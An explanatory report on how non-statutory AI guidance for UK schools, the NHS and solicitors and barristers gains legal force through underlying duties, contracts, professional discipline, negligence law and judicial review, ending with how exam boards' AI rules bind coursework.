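# Non-statutory guidance on AI in UK schools, the NHS and the legal profession

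## What is non-statutory sector guidance, and why does the UK rely on it for AI?

Non-statutory guidance is advice that a public or professional body issues without a specific power in an Act of Parliament, so ignoring it is not in itself unlawful. Most rules on artificial intelligence for UK schools, the NHS and law firms take this form. A teacher in England who wants to know whether a chatbot may help mark essays will find a Department for Education policy paper on generative AI (software that produces text or images on request) and some rules from the exam boards' membership body. A GP who wants to know whether a chatbot may summarise a hospital letter will find NHS England guidance on AI tools that record a consultation and draft the note. A solicitor who wants to know whether a chatbot may look for case law will find a risk report from the Solicitors Regulation Authority and a guide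 from the Law Society. Parliament has not passed an AI statute that settles any of these questions.

All three already have binding duties that predate chatbots. Data protection law limits what the teacher and the GP may type into a chatbot about a pupil or a patient. The solicitor owes clients confidentiality and must not mislead a court. This report calls a binding duty of this kind an underlying duty, whether it comes from statute, a contract, court rules or a professional code. Most AI guidance is an interpretation of an underlying duty, in which the issuing body sets out what it thinks the duty requires when software does part of the work.

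### From Acts to advice

UK public bodies use several kinds of instrument, and the word "guidance" in a title does not reliably show which kind a document is. The table lists them from most to least binding.

| Instrument | Who makes it | Legal force | An AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act of Parliament | Parliament | Binding; courts enforce it | Automated Vehicles Act 2024, on self-driving vehicles in Great Britain |
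| Regulations | Usually ministers, under a power in an Act | Binding, within the limits of that power | Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which cover diagnostic software, AI included |
| Regulator's conditions | A regulator, under a power in an Act | Binding on the organisations it regulates, which it can fine or exclude | Ofqual's requirement that bodies offering qualifications take all reasonable steps to prevent malpractice, which includes cheating with AI |
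| Statutory guidance | Usually a minister, under a power in an Act | The bodies it addresses must normally have regard to it, or follow it unless they have good reason not to | *Keeping Children Safe in Education*, for schools in England, which since 2025 has pointed them to safety expectations for generative AI products |
| Non-statutory guidance | A public or professional body, with no specific power | None of its own | NHS England's 2025 guidance on AI tools that draft consultation notes |
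| A representative body's advice | A body that speaks for a profession | None of its own, and the body cannot discipline anyone | The Bar Council's January 2024 advice to barristers on ChatGPT and similar tools |

The last row is strictly a type of the one above it, but it has its own row because its issuers have no disciplinary power. The Bar Council, for example, attaches a notice to its AI advice saying that the barristers' regulator is not bound by it. The quickest way to tell statutory from non-statutory guidance is to check whether it cites the legal power under which it was issued. *Keeping Children Safe in Education*, which is statutory, cites the Education Act 2002 on its opening pages, while the Department for Education's policy paper on generative AI cites no such power.

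This order ranks documents by legal form, not by the consequences of ignoring them. For example, the exam boards' rules on AI in coursework come from a membership body with no statutory power, but a student who breaks them can lose a qualification.

### Who issues what

Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland run their own school systems, so the Department for Education's guidance covers only England. Ofqual, England's qualifications regulator, sets binding rules called the Conditions of Recognition for awarding organisations, the bodies it recognises to offer qualifications. It has no authority over schools. Four awarding organisations, known as exam boards, offer GCSEs and A levels in England: AQA, OCR, Pearson and WJEC. They and several others belong to the Joint Council for Qualifications (JCQ), which writes common rules for schools and colleges, including rules on AI in non-exam assessment,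 meaning coursework and other assessed work that students do outside a formal exam. JCQ also has members in Wales and Northern Ireland, so its rules apply beyond England, unlike the department's guidance.

Of the three sectors, health has the most bodies involved. NHS England, which runs the health service in England, wrote the guidance on note-drafting tools. In March 2025 the government announced that it would abolish NHS England and move its work into the Department of Health and Social Care, so the name on later documents may change. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates medical devices, including software that helps to diagnose. The Care Quality Commission (CQC) inspects hospitals and GP practices in England, and the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) assesses whether treatments and technologies are good value for the NHS. The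 General Medical Council (GMC) regulates doctors across the UK and can discipline them. The British Medical Association (BMA), their trade union and representative body, advises doctors but cannot discipline them.

A GP practice might ask which of these to read first. The MHRA, NICE, the CQC and the Health Research Authority, which oversees research involving patients, set up a joint AI and Digital Regulations Service to give one answer. The UK government's *Implementing the UK’s AI regulatory principles* (2024) gives visit counts up to February 2024 of just over 3,800 for the service's pages for organisations adopting AI and about 2,800 for its pages for developers. These are small numbers for a health service with well over a million staff, although the joint service was still new.

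The legal profession separates discipline from advice more clearly. In England and Wales, the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) regulates solicitors and the Bar Standards Board (BSB) regulates barristers, while the Law Society and the Bar Council represent them. Scotland and Northern Ireland have their own arrangements, and the Law Society of Scotland both regulates and represents solicitors. The courts are a separate source of guidance and rules. Senior judges in England and Wales first issued AI guidance to their colleagues in December 2023. The rules of court procedure, and the practice directions that supplement them, bind everyone who brings a case.

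### How the UK came to this arrangement

The government made its choice in a white paper of March 2023, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. Ministers decided against a new AI regulator and against a general AI statute. They wrote five principles and asked existing regulators to interpret and apply them, each within its own remit:

- Safety, security and robustness: an AI system should work reliably and safely throughout its life, and someone should keep checking the risks.
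- Appropriate transparency and explainability: people should be able to find out when an organisation is using AI and, to a suitable degree, how it reaches its results.
- Fairness: AI should not undermine people's legal rights or discriminate against them unfairly.
- Accountability and governance: it should be clear who answers for an AI system.
- Contestability and redress: people should have a way to challenge a harmful outcome.

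These principles deliberately make no mention of schools, clinics or courts. Fairness to a student suspected of using a chatbot has little in common with fairness to a patient whose skin tone a diagnostic tool handles badly, and the white paper left each regulator to work out what fairness required in its own sector. It also raised the possibility of a statutory duty on regulators to have due regard to the principles, to be introduced after a trial period, when Parliament had time.

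In February 2024 the government published its response to the consultation on the white paper. It kept the principles voluntary, left the statutory duty for later, and announced £10 million to build up regulators' expertise in AI. It also asked a number of regulators to publish their approach to AI by the end of April. All three sectors had a regulator on that list: Ofqual for qualifications, the MHRA for medical devices and, for law, the Legal Services Board, which oversees the SRA and the BSB. According to Gilbert + Tobin's *Will the UK’s unique AI regulatory model survive its election*, ministers said they would legislate on the most capable AI models only if they found that existing mitigations were no longer adequate, that they had a targeted intervention ready, that they lacked confidence in voluntary measures and that existing legal powers could not deal with the risk. The Australian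 law firm read these demanding tests as a way of putting off legislation.

On the same day as the response, the government issued its initial guidance to regulators on applying the principles and writing their own guidance. It said at the outset that the principles were voluntary and that how regulators considered them was "ultimately at regulators' discretion". A regulator whose existing rules did not distinguish between technologies could set aside parts of the guidance if it was satisfied that those rules covered AI adequately. The government suggested that regulators could publish a plan for AI and keep it current, describe what fairness means in their own sector, encourage firms to tell people how to contest a decision, and cite technical standards without requiring anyone to use them. It preferred material that improves understanding to step-by-step procedures.

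According to that guidance, a regulator can hold a company to account only if the company falls within its remit. The makers of general-purpose chatbots do not answer to Ofqual or the SRA, so guidance in those sectors applies to the exam boards, schools and solicitors who use the tools. Medical software is the partial exception, because a developer that sells a product for diagnosis comes under the MHRA.

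The government planned a fuller second version of the guidance by summer 2024, followed by joint work with regulators on shared documents, but a general election came first, in July 2024. Labour won with a manifesto that promised binding regulation for the few companies developing the most powerful models and left the sector-led arrangement for everyone else largely unchanged. The European Union had meanwhile chosen a binding law across all sectors, the AI Act.

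### Where things stand in December 2026

The UK still has no general AI Act. A private member's bill to create an AI authority was introduced in the House of Lords on 4 March 2025 (Digital Policy Alert, *United Kingdom*) but did not become law. In November 2026 the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, a cross-party group of MPs, found in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that the country also lacks a legislative framework for frontier AI, the most capable models. Ministers do not seem eager to introduce one. On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, told the BBC that a UK AI law could cut Britain off from the newest models (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*).

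The government is promising a different bill, the Regulating for Growth Bill, which UK Parliament (2026) listed in its programme for the parliamentary session on 14 May. The bill's main connection with AI is the regulatory sandbox, in which a business tries out a product under supervision with some of the usual rules relaxed. *Regulatory sandboxes* (UK government, 2026) describes powers to modify or disapply legislation temporarily for approved businesses, and to make the change permanent where a trial shows that the new approach is safe and effective. *UK legislative plan keeps AI focus on growth, stays quiet on broader regulation* (Figueiredo, 2026) noted that companies could test AI tools with fewer safeguards under controlled conditions, and that industry groups welcomed the plan but complained that businesses still lacked clarity.

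The bill has moved slowly. When HM Treasury issued *Chancellor takes axe to delays holding back growth* (2026), a press release of 7 September, the powers were still to come, and the chancellor, John Healey, undertook to have them ready for use in 2027. The bill does not appear to have reached Parliament by early December. Even if it passes as ministers describe it, teachers and solicitors may notice little, because the sandbox powers would affect legislation, and the documents they consult about AI are mostly not legislation.

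The government has recently sought some powers over AI. In October 2026 ministers tabled a new clause for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. In a critical comment piece, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) describes the clause as giving the government broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. These powers would concern developers and the security of their products, not whether a GP uses a chatbot.

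### The reasons for guidance, and the first objection

Ministers most readily cite speed. A regulator can revise a web page in weeks, while an Act needs parliamentary time and regulations often need consultation first. The Treasury's September press release gives the example of compulsory microchipping for cats. In 2019, 99% of respondents to a call for evidence supported it, but the change still took nearly five years and two further consultations. The Treasury was arguing for less consultation in general, not about AI, but a five-year wait would make any rule based on what chatbots could do when officials drafted it obsolete.

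The UK also relies on sector guidance because regulators know their own sectors. The February 2024 guidance explained that the government did not want to duplicate or contradict regulators' work, since "they know their remits best". An official in a central AI office would have to learn how coursework moderation works, or what a clinical safety case contains, before writing anything useful about either.

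The argument for flexibility is that an AI tool's risk depends on its use. The same chatbot may draft a school quiz and a hospital discharge letter, but only a mistake in the letter can endanger a patient. The law firm Wiggin, summarising a 2024 report by the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, describes the aim as avoiding "unnecessary blanket rules" that treat every AI technology alike. Guidance can also leave room for the professional judgement that doctors and lawyers expect to exercise.

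Critics object that non-statutory guidance obliges no one to act. A regulator that publishes nothing in response to the five AI principles breaks no rule. Many UK regulators have a statutory duty to consider economic growth, which the law firm Pinsent Masons reports the Regulating for Growth Bill would strengthen, but they have no equivalent duty to consider the AI principles. Similarly, a head teacher or practice manager does not break the law merely by never reading the guidance.

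The MPs who reported in 2024 largely agreed with using existing regulators, according to Computer Weekly, but wanted the next government to be ready to legislate if the approach fell short. They asked for an analysis of whether there was a "regulatory gap" and doubted that regulators had the means to carry out their role under the white paper. The £10 million was "clearly insufficient" compared with even the UK revenues of the leading AI developers, according to a press release carried by Wired-Gov.

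By November 2026 the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee was making a sharper version of the complaint about frontier models. It argued that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that government testers see a model before release, that companies disclose incidents, or that anyone acts when official and company assessments of safety differ. The argument applies less strongly to schools, because AI developers have far more to gain from holding back than a school does.

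Defenders of guidance reply that the objection overlooks existing rules. The 2024 guidance for regulators states that the principles do not displace existing legislation, and existing rules may already deal with many of the risks of AI. On this view, a GP who ignores NHS England's advice and lets an invented symptom into a patient's record is answerable to the GMC, whatever the legal status of the advice.

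## How can a document that is not law have legal consequences?

The defenders' reply works only if the GMC, or someone else with power over the GP, can use the advice that the GP ignored. Guidance commonly connects with binding rules in six ways, some much easier to use than others.

| How guidance takes effect | Who can enforce | Against whom | What the enforcer must prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| It interprets an underlying duty | Whoever enforces that duty, usually a regulator or a court | Anyone who owes the duty | Breach of the duty; ignoring the guidance is evidence of it |
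| A contract or membership agreement incorporates it | The other party | Whoever signed the agreement | That the agreement includes the document, and that the signatory broke it |
| A professional regulator uses it to judge conduct | The regulator, in serious cases before a tribunal | Members of the profession | Conduct that fell seriously short of the professional code |
| A court uses it to set the standard of care | The person harmed | The professional, the employer or an NHS trust | A duty of care, a breach of it, and harm that the breach caused |
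| A buyer makes it a condition of purchase | The buyer | The supplier | Nothing before the sale; breach of contract afterwards |
| Statutory guidance refers to it | Inspectors, ministers or a court | The bodies that the statutory guidance addresses | That the body disregarded the statutory guidance without good reason |

### Guidance as evidence

Suppose a school in England lets staff paste pupils' medical details into a free chatbot, against the Department for Education's advice. If the data protection regulator investigates, it has to decide whether the school handled the data lawfully and securely. Ignoring the advice does not by itself prove that the school failed to do so, but the regulator can use the advice to show what a careful school would have known. The school can reply that it protected the data in another, equally effective way.

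Under the Road Traffic Act 1988, breaking the Highway Code does not in itself make a driver liable, but either side in a court case can rely on the breach. The code of practice under the Mental Health Act 1983 carries a similar notice that "failure to follow it could be referred to in evidence in legal proceedings". AI guidance has no such clause behind it, so the court or regulator decides how much weight it deserves.

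Following guidance is also evidence, but it is not a complete defence. Police in England and Wales followed a statutory code that treated 17-year-olds in custody as adults, until the High Court held that the Home Secretary had breached the teenagers' human rights by failing to revise it. In *When is guidance 'statutory' and does it matter?*, the solicitor and social worker Allan Norman concluded from this case that statutory guidance can add detail to a legal obligation but cannot reduce the protection of human rights. Non-statutory guidance presumably cannot reduce it either.

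### Contracts and membership agreements

A contract can turn advice into an obligation between its parties. For example, schools must accept JCQ's regulations to enter students for GCSEs. A law firm that writes the Law Society's guide to generative AI into its staff policy can discipline a paralegal who ignores it, which the Law Society itself could not do.

A contract term requiring compliance with guidance is easier to enforce than an underlying duty. The firm need not show that the guide is sensible, or that the paralegal harmed a client. It needs to prove only the clause and the breach, although a party that wants substantial damages must also prove a loss. Most difficulties come from the drafting. Guidance often uses phrases such as "staff should consider", and it is hard to prove that someone failed to consider something. Guidance also changes, so a contract has to make clear whether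 it adopts the version in force at signing or each new version.

### Professional discipline

The GMC, the SRA and the BSB each enforce a code of conduct. They need to prove their case only on the balance of probabilities, meaning that it is more likely than not to be true, and they do not need to show that anyone was harmed. The codes set general duties, such as competence and honesty, and AI guidance helps a regulator apply them to a particular tool.

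Guidance also makes ignorance a poor excuse. A barrister who puts a false citation before a court has broken a professional duty, even if they never read the Bar Council's advice on ChatGPT. But that advice has been public for nearly three years, so a barrister would now struggle to argue that the risk was obscure. The BSB can cite the advice to show this, even though the advice does not bind it.

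### Negligence

A patient or client who sues for negligence must show that the professional owed them a duty of care, fell below the standard the law requires, and so caused the harm. Guidance is mainly relevant to the standard of care.

In England and Wales the starting point is *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957). John Bolam suffered fractures when a hospital gave him electroconvulsive therapy without a muscle-relaxing drug, at a time when doctors disagreed about whether to use one. His claim failed. Under the Bolam test, a professional is not negligent if a responsible body of professional opinion accepts the practice as proper, even if other professionals would have acted differently. *Bolitho v City & Hackney Health Authority*, reported in 1998, added that the supporting opinion must withstand logical analysis, which Legal Futures' *The evolving standard* calls an important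 control. A defendant therefore cannot win merely by showing that some colleagues follow the same practice.

Guidance from a national body is good evidence of what responsible professionals think, but a doctor who departs from it can call experts who would have done the same, and may well succeed if the guidance is out of date or does not suit the patient. After *Bolitho*, those experts have to explain why the reasons behind the guidance did not apply.

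Very few cases about AI have reached the courts, as the barrister Anirudh Mandagere (2026) noted in *You could be liable for not using AI*. Lawyers rely for now on the *Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms* from the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT), a group that clarifies how English law applies to new technology. The Ministry of Justice supports its work, and its chair at publication was Sir Geoffrey Vos, the Master of the Rolls (the senior civil judge in England and Wales). The UKJT published the final version on 7 July 2026 (Fountain Court Chambers, *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms*, 2026).

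*Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* (Lavy, Munden and colleagues) covers only harm that nobody intended. Its main conclusion, which barely changed between the draft and the final version, is that the existing law of contract and tort (civil wrongs such as negligence) will govern most cases, as summarised in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026). The statement does not bind any court, but it may still have legal consequences. In December 2019 a High Court judge adopted the UKJT's earlier reasoning on cryptoassets within weeks of its publication.

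The law firm Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) gives the fullest account of liability for health care professionals who use AI. A court will need expert evidence of what a reasonable professional would have done with the particular task, and will consider any regulatory guidelines as part of that assessment. The Taskforce expects professionals to have checked a tool properly before adopting it and to oversee its output. Someone who does not understand the tool well enough will struggle to show reasonable care.

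The UKJT also considered professionals who do not use AI. Its example is a radiologist who reads scans without using an available system that is good at finding tumours. Whether that is negligent depends on whether a reasonable professional of comparable rank or specialism would have used AI. Legal Futures' *Lawyers "could be negligent" for failing to use AI* quotes the taskforce as saying that this will depend on "professional bodies' regulations and/or guidance (if any)" and on expert evidence. Bodies that issue guidance therefore have some influence over the law of negligence. If a royal college recommends an AI tool, its members will find it harder to defend working without one, even though the college cannot order them to use it.

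For now, the Bolam test would probably protect a radiologist who reads scans without AI. As long as a responsible body of radiologists still works this way, and can give logical reasons for doing so, a claimant will find it hard to prove that it was negligent. That protection will weaken as the tools improve and more hospitals adopt them. A commentator in the Law Gazette argued that the UK makes almost none of this technology, and that lawyers should be more careful about depending on foreign suppliers who could one day switch it off, but that is a policy argument and would not help the radiologist in court.

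Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights is less satisfied with the existing law than the UKJT. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (September 2026), it called the legal landscape "patchy and confused" and objected that developers can pass liability on to the organisations that use their products. The UKJT considered whether judges have the principles they need to decide a claim, which they probably do. The committee was more concerned with people who never find out that AI affected them, and with who ends up paying.

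### An invented case: the unread note

A GP in England, Dr Hall, uses a free transcription app to draft consultation notes. NHS England advises practices to choose tools that meet its standards, and clinicians to check each draft before saving it. Dr Hall does neither. A patient mentions an allergy to penicillin, the app writes "no known allergies", and Dr Hall saves the note unread. A month later a colleague relies on the record and prescribes amoxicillin, a type of penicillin. The patient spends a week in intensive care.

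The patient sues for negligence. Nobody disputes that Dr Hall owed a duty of care. To prove a breach, the patient's lawyers cite NHS England's advice on checking drafts and call an expert GP, who testifies that competent doctors read a note before saving it. Dr Hall would have to show that a responsible body of GPs saves AI drafts unread and that there is a logical reason for the practice. The guidance strengthens the patient's case, but the patient could probably win without it, because doctors already had to keep accurate records before software drafted them.

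NHS England's advice on choosing a tool is less useful to the patient. If an approved product would have made the same mistake, then choosing a free app did not cause the injury, even though it clearly went against the guidance. Dr Hall's failure to read the draft did cause it, because Dr Hall had heard about the allergy and would have corrected the entry. The practice might argue that the colleague should also have asked about allergies. The claim could still succeed, since the UKJT saw no reason in principle why a claimant could not rely on a "material contribution" to the damage in an AI case. Burges Salmon's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong* explains this as an alternative to proving that the harm would not have happened but for the defendant's mistake. The damages would depend on the injury, so Dr Hall would not pay more for ignoring two pieces of advice instead of one.

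If Dr Hall had used an approved tool and read the draft with reasonable care but missed a subtle error, the main defence would be that the doctor had followed the guidance, and the patient might have no claim against the doctor. The patient could try to claim against the developer instead, but the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which makes producers liable for defective products, is hard to apply to software that is not part of a physical product. According to Clyde & Co, the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, planned to consult later in 2026 on changing this.

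The GMC, by contrast, does not have to prove harm, so it could investigate even if the colleague had spotted the false entry in time. It would have to prove the facts on the balance of probabilities, then persuade a tribunal that they amounted to misconduct and that Dr Hall's fitness to practise is currently impaired. The GMC would apply its own professional standards, and NHS England's advice would matter mainly as evidence of what Dr Hall knew. A doctor who had read the advice and then saved hundreds of drafts unread would look reckless. One who made a single mistake, admitted it and changed the habit might keep a clean record. The patient would receive no compensation from the GMC proceedings, whatever the outcome.

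If Dr Hall worked for an NHS hospital, the patient would probably sue the trust instead. An employer is liable for its staff's negligence, and the UKJT considers that a trust using AI diagnostic tools still owes its patients a duty it cannot delegate. The trust would be unlikely to escape liability by blaming a defective tool, although it could try to recover the money from the supplier.

### Conditions of purchase

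Buyers can act on guidance before anything goes wrong. An NHS body, for example, can refuse to buy a note-drafting tool that does not meet NHS England's requirements, which gives the supplier a commercial reason to comply with a document that does not bind it.

Schools can also use the Department for Education's product safety standards in their contracts with AI suppliers. The department published the standards as *Generative AI* (2025) for companies that develop or supply AI products for schools and colleges, and revised them in January 2026. In *The DfE updates its Gen AI product safety standards*, the law firm Stone King highlights new requirements on mental health and on manipulating users for commercial gain. The standards also require suppliers to build filters for harmful content into the product instead of relying on add-ons. A school can copy these requirements into its tender documents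 and ask each bidder for evidence that it meets them. If the winning bidder promises in the contract to meet them and fails to, the school can sue without proving that any pupil came to harm.

This approach depends on a purchase. A teacher who uses a free chatbot on a personal phone has bought nothing, and the school has no contract with the chatbot's provider.

### A reference in statutory guidance

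The product standards are also linked to statutory guidance through *Keeping Children Safe in Education*, a new edition of which has been in force since 1 September 2026. According to the online safety charity SWGfL's *Keeping Children Safe in Education 2026* (2026), the new edition refers to the standards in its material on filtering and monitoring, the systems that block harmful content and alert staff to worrying activity. It uses the standards' earlier title, "product safety expectations", and presents them as helping schools understand how the filtering and monitoring requirements apply to generative AI.

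A reference of this kind does not turn the standards into statutory guidance. A House of Lords committee distinguished three grades of guidance: guidance that people must comply with, guidance to which they must have regard, and guidance that "simply assists but does not direct". *Judicial Review and Guidance* (Hickman and Poole, 2023) illustrates the strongest grade with a 2018 Act on the use of force in mental health units. Whether force counts as "negligible" under that Act depends on ministers' guidance, so the guidance effectively completes the statute. The product standards seem to belong to the weakest grade, since the Department for Education claims only that using them "could help" schools to comply with the safeguarding guidance and other duties.

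Norman found a similar problem in the 2013 edition of *Working Together*, England's statutory guidance on protecting children. An appendix listed supplementary guidance over three pages but did not make clear whether anyone had to follow it. Norman compared the appendix to a reading list.

The reference still has some practical effect because the requirements around it are firmer. Schools must now review their filtering and monitoring at least once every academic year, make a named senior leader responsible for the review, and record the checks. If a school introduced a chatbot and left it out of the review, an Ofsted inspector could criticise the school for disregarding the safeguarding guidance, and the product standards would help show what a proper review of a chatbot looks like. The inspector would not have to prove that the chatbot failed any particular standard, and failing one would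 not automatically put the school in breach.

### When a public body may depart from guidance

Schools, councils and NHS trusts are public bodies, and someone with a sufficient interest in one of their decisions can ask the High Court for a judicial review of whether it was lawful. The claimant must act quickly, normally within three months. If the claim succeeds, the court usually quashes the decision without awarding compensation. A private law firm does not face judicial review for ignoring AI guidance.

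The leading judgment on departures from a statutory code is the House of Lords' *R (on the application of Munjaz) v Mersey Care NHS Trust* (2005). Mr Munjaz was a patient at Ashworth, a high-security psychiatric hospital that sometimes kept him in seclusion, meaning supervised confinement in a room to protect other people. The code of practice under the Mental Health Act called for a doctor to review each seclusion every four hours, but from the eighth day Ashworth's policy required only three medical reviews a week.

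Lord Bingham, who gave the main judgment, described the code as guidance, not instruction, but "much more than mere advice". He said a hospital should consider it with great care and depart from it only for cogent reasons, which the court should examine closely. He accepted Ashworth's reasons. The code was written for psychiatric hospitals in general and did not deal with patients who needed seclusion for more than a few days, and Parliament had left the final decision to the people who ran the hospitals. The Court of Appeal had been stricter, allowing exceptions for individual patients or well-defined groups but not a departure as general policy. Lord Bingham thought this took away judgement that Parliament had meant local managers to exercise. Lord Steyn dissented, pointing out that Ashworth's policy gave vulnerable patients somewhat less protection than the code.

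AI guidance rarely has a statute behind it, so a later High Court case, *Ali v Newham* (2012), is more relevant. The Department for Transport had issued non-statutory guidance on tactile paving, the textured surface that warns visually impaired people of a road crossing. The London borough of Newham adopted its own version, which left out the paving at new crossings without signals and used grey instead of the recommended red at new crossings with signals. Mr Ali, who was visually impaired, challenged the council's version and won.

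The council argued that the court should not turn non-binding guidance into mandatory rules. Mr Justice Kenneth Parker saw some force in this, but held that the weight of guidance depends on its context, including who wrote it, how thorough the work was, whether the authors had weighed the competing interests of the people affected, how important the public policy behind it was, and how it was worded. The paving guidance was strong on all these factors. Its authors had consulted organisations for blind people and recognised that the paving could hurt some other pedestrians. They had used imperative terms because blind people need crossings to be consistent from place to place. Newham therefore had to follow the guidance unless the council had good reason not to.

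Newham lost mainly because it did not engage with that reasoning. Local Government Lawyer's *Decision to depart from national guidance on tactile paving "unlawful"* reports that the judge found the council had essentially kept its existing approach because it believed this was good enough. Ashworth, by contrast, had given the court detailed statements from its doctors and managers explaining why the code did not suit its patients. An NHS trust that wants to depart from national AI guidance would be wise to write down its reasons before doing so, and to respond to the guidance's own reasons.

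The lawyer Ed Mitchell, in *Legal update*, took the Newham ruling to mean that some non-statutory guidance has much the same legal effect as statutory guidance. That is true of guidance as good as the paving document in that case, but the Legal Action Group's *R (Mohammed Mohsan Ali) v Newham LBC* uses the case to show how much these decisions depend on context. Under the judge's criteria, the weight of AI guidance would vary. A detailed national document, written by clinicians after wide consultation, might carry real weight. The government's 2024 guidance to regulators would carry little, because it left almost everything to their discretion.

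A public body can also act unlawfully by following guidance too rigidly. If Parliament has given it discretion, it must remain willing to consider exceptions, however mandatory the guidance sounds. Ministers can rewrite guidance they find inconvenient. After the High Court ruled against a Home Office policy on second medical opinions for immigration detainees, the Home Secretary consulted on new statutory guidance that provided for such opinions. The new guidance took effect in May 2024, as the Court of Appeal recounted in *Medical Justice v The Secretary of State for the Home Department*.

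### When guidance is itself unlawful

Guidance can also be wrong about the law. The current test for when that makes it unlawful comes from the UK Supreme Court's decision in *R (A) v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2021). The Home Office had issued non-statutory guidance to the police on telling members of the public, such as a child's parent, about someone's convictions for child sex offences. A man with such convictions argued that the guidance was unlawful because it did not make clear enough when officers must hear from the offender first.

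The court found the guidance lawful. It took its test from *Gillick* (1985), in which a mother had challenged government advice to doctors on contraception for girls under 16: does the guidance authorise or approve unlawful conduct by the people to whom it is directed? The judges described three ways in which guidance can fail:

- It contains a wrong statement of law that will lead people who follow it to break a legal duty.
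- The issuing body has a duty to give accurate legal advice and gets the law wrong or leaves out something essential.
- The issuing body has no such duty, but it sets out to give a full account of the law and the result is misleading.

Gaps alone do not make guidance unlawful. The judges reasoned that a stricter test would discourage public bodies from publishing guidance and push them into spending large sums on drafting legal textbooks. But a gap can make guidance unlawful when the guidance appears to be complete. In 2012 a court declared an earlier version of the same police guidance unlawful because it set out what looked like a full procedure but included no step for considering whether to hear from the offender.

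Most AI guidance would pass this test. A government document that told teachers they could put any pupil's records into any chatbot would approve breaches of data protection law, and a court could declare it unlawful. A two-page note on lesson planning that never mentioned data protection would probably be lawful, since nobody would take it for a full account of the law. The note would be little help to a teacher who relied on it and leaked pupils' data, because the school's duty under data protection law would not have changed.

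Hickman and Poole accept that the courts needed to set some limits on challenges to guidance. But they argue that the reasoning in this case and two others went further than necessary, and could unsettle an approach that was generally working well.

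## How do exam boards' AI rules reach a student's coursework?

A student in England who submits a chatbot's essay as their own A level coursework breaks no Act of Parliament, but can lose the whole A level. The penalty rests on a series of documents, from a statute to a form the student signs. Most are binding on those they apply to, and the advice matters mainly when someone has to decide what a binding document requires.

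Most GCSEs and A levels now depend entirely on exams, but extended writing still accounts for 20% of the marks in history and English A levels, according to Schools Week's *Ofqual boss hears pupils confessions on AI*, and the essays can run to 4,000 words. Students work on them over a long period, partly at home and usually with free use of the internet, so they can use a chatbot for much of the work unobserved.

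### Parliament, Ofqual and the exam boards

The Apprenticeships, Skills, Children and Learning Act 2009 created Ofqual and gave it the power to recognise awarding organisations and attach conditions to that recognition. Ofqual can fine an organisation that breaks a condition up to 10% of its turnover and, in the most serious cases, withdraw its recognition.

The two most relevant Conditions of Recognition are A6 and A8. A6 requires awarding organisations to identify and monitor risks, including risks to their assessments. A8 requires them to take all reasonable steps to prevent malpractice, and to investigate and manage it when they suspect it. Ofqual wrote neither with chatbots in mind, and "all reasonable steps" is open to interpretation. Ofqual explains the phrase in its statutory guidance on malpractice, which awarding organisations must have regard to, and in advice notes such as *Artificial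 intelligence malpractice and assessment* (2026), which have no statutory force.

The exam boards jointly meet much of their duty under A8. JCQ's *Suspected malpractice policies and procedures* sets out how they investigate cheating, and takes precedence if it conflicts with a board's own regulations.

### The contract with the school

Ofqual has no authority over schools, so the boards bind them by contract. Under JCQ's *General Regulations for Approved Centres* (2026), a school enters a contract with a board when the board approves it as a "centre", the boards' term for any place that runs their assessments. The terms include the regulations and "any other documents published by the JCQ, the awarding bodies or the ...". Read literally, this wording would include even Ofqual's advice to schools, although a board could hardly enforce a document that only makes suggestions.

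Another clause, more useful to the boards, requires schools to run assessments in accordance with a list of JCQ documents "where relevant", including *AI Use in Assessments*. JCQ describes this document on its website as "rules and guidance", and it contains both. Teachers must not accept work that is not the student's own, but schools are only advised to "consider" restricting access to chatbots on their networks, so a school that leaves them unblocked has not necessarily broken the contract.

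JCQ's *Instructions for conducting non-examination assessments (GCE & GCSE specifications)* (2026) require schools to ensure that the work each student submits is their own. JCQ cites paragraph 5.3(k) of the General Regulations as the basis for this rule, but that paragraph makes the head responsible for arrangements that ensure students produce coursework, and teachers authenticate and mark it, in line with the boards' instructions. The loose citation makes little practical difference because the contract covers both documents.

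Every head must confirm by the end of October each year that the school is following the latest regulations, and may not delegate the task. If a school does not respond, the boards suspend its status, and it cannot enter students or receive question papers. Breaking the regulations can count as malpractice by the school, and the boards can ultimately withdraw their approval of the school.

The school must also have a written malpractice policy, which a senior leader reviews every year and inspectors can ask to see. The policy has to explain what AI is, when students may use it, how they should acknowledge it and how the school will treat misuse. Schools seem to rely on templates. Deyes High School's *Examination Malpractice Policy* (2026) and Witchford Village College's *Malpractice Policy (Exams/Assessments)* (2026), for example, open with the same sentence apart from the school's name.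 A template is a sensible way to cover the compulsory points, but JCQ also expects a school to decide how it will prevent and identify AI misuse in each subject with coursework, and someone who knows the subject has to work that out.

### Two signatures

Once the student has finished, both student and teacher sign a declaration. The teacher confirms that the work is solely the student's and that the student completed it under the required conditions. To do this, the teacher must know the student's usual standard well enough to judge whether the student is capable of the work. A teacher who cannot confirm both points must refuse the work and record a mark of zero.

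City & Guilds, a mainly vocational awarding organisation, has students and assessors sign a *Declaration of authenticity* (2026). The student declares that the work is their own and that they have clearly acknowledged any use of AI. The assessor confirms that the school took "all reasonable steps" to ensure this, including steps against AI misuse. Condition A8 uses the same phrase. The boards owe that duty to Ofqual, the General Regulations pass it to schools, and an individual teacher vouches for it on the form. A false declaration by either signatory is malpractice.

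Pearson's *Updated non-examination assessment authentication sheets for all English qualifications* (2026), a notice to schools in August, announced that all awarding organisations had updated the wording on AI in their authentication sheets. Schools must use the new sheets for English coursework in the June 2027 exams, and Pearson will treat not using them as malpractice. Pearson made an exception for schools that had already completed old sheets for November 2026.

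The student is not a party to the contract between the school and the board. The board does not need a contract with the student, because it decides whether to award the qualification.

| Link | Applies to | Does it bind? |
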